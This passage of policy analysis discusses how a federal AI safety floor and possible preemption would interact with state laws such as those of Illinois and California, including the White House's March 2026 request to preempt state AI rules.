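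Even if Congress preempted nothing, a federal floor would still change what some state laws require. Illinois lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own, so a federal audit requirement might replace the Illinois audit. A federal floor would also weaken two arguments governors have used against state bills, namely that their state would be going first and that companies would face a patchwork of rules. Governors could still raise both objections to a state rule stricter than the federal one.

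None of these proposals is law, and the president has a veto too. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws. If Trump made preemption a condition of signing, members of Congress would have to decide how much state law to give up for federal powers over dangerous models. California's proposed safety standards would probably be most at risk, because they would regulate how companies develop models, the area where the administration has most wanted a single national rule.
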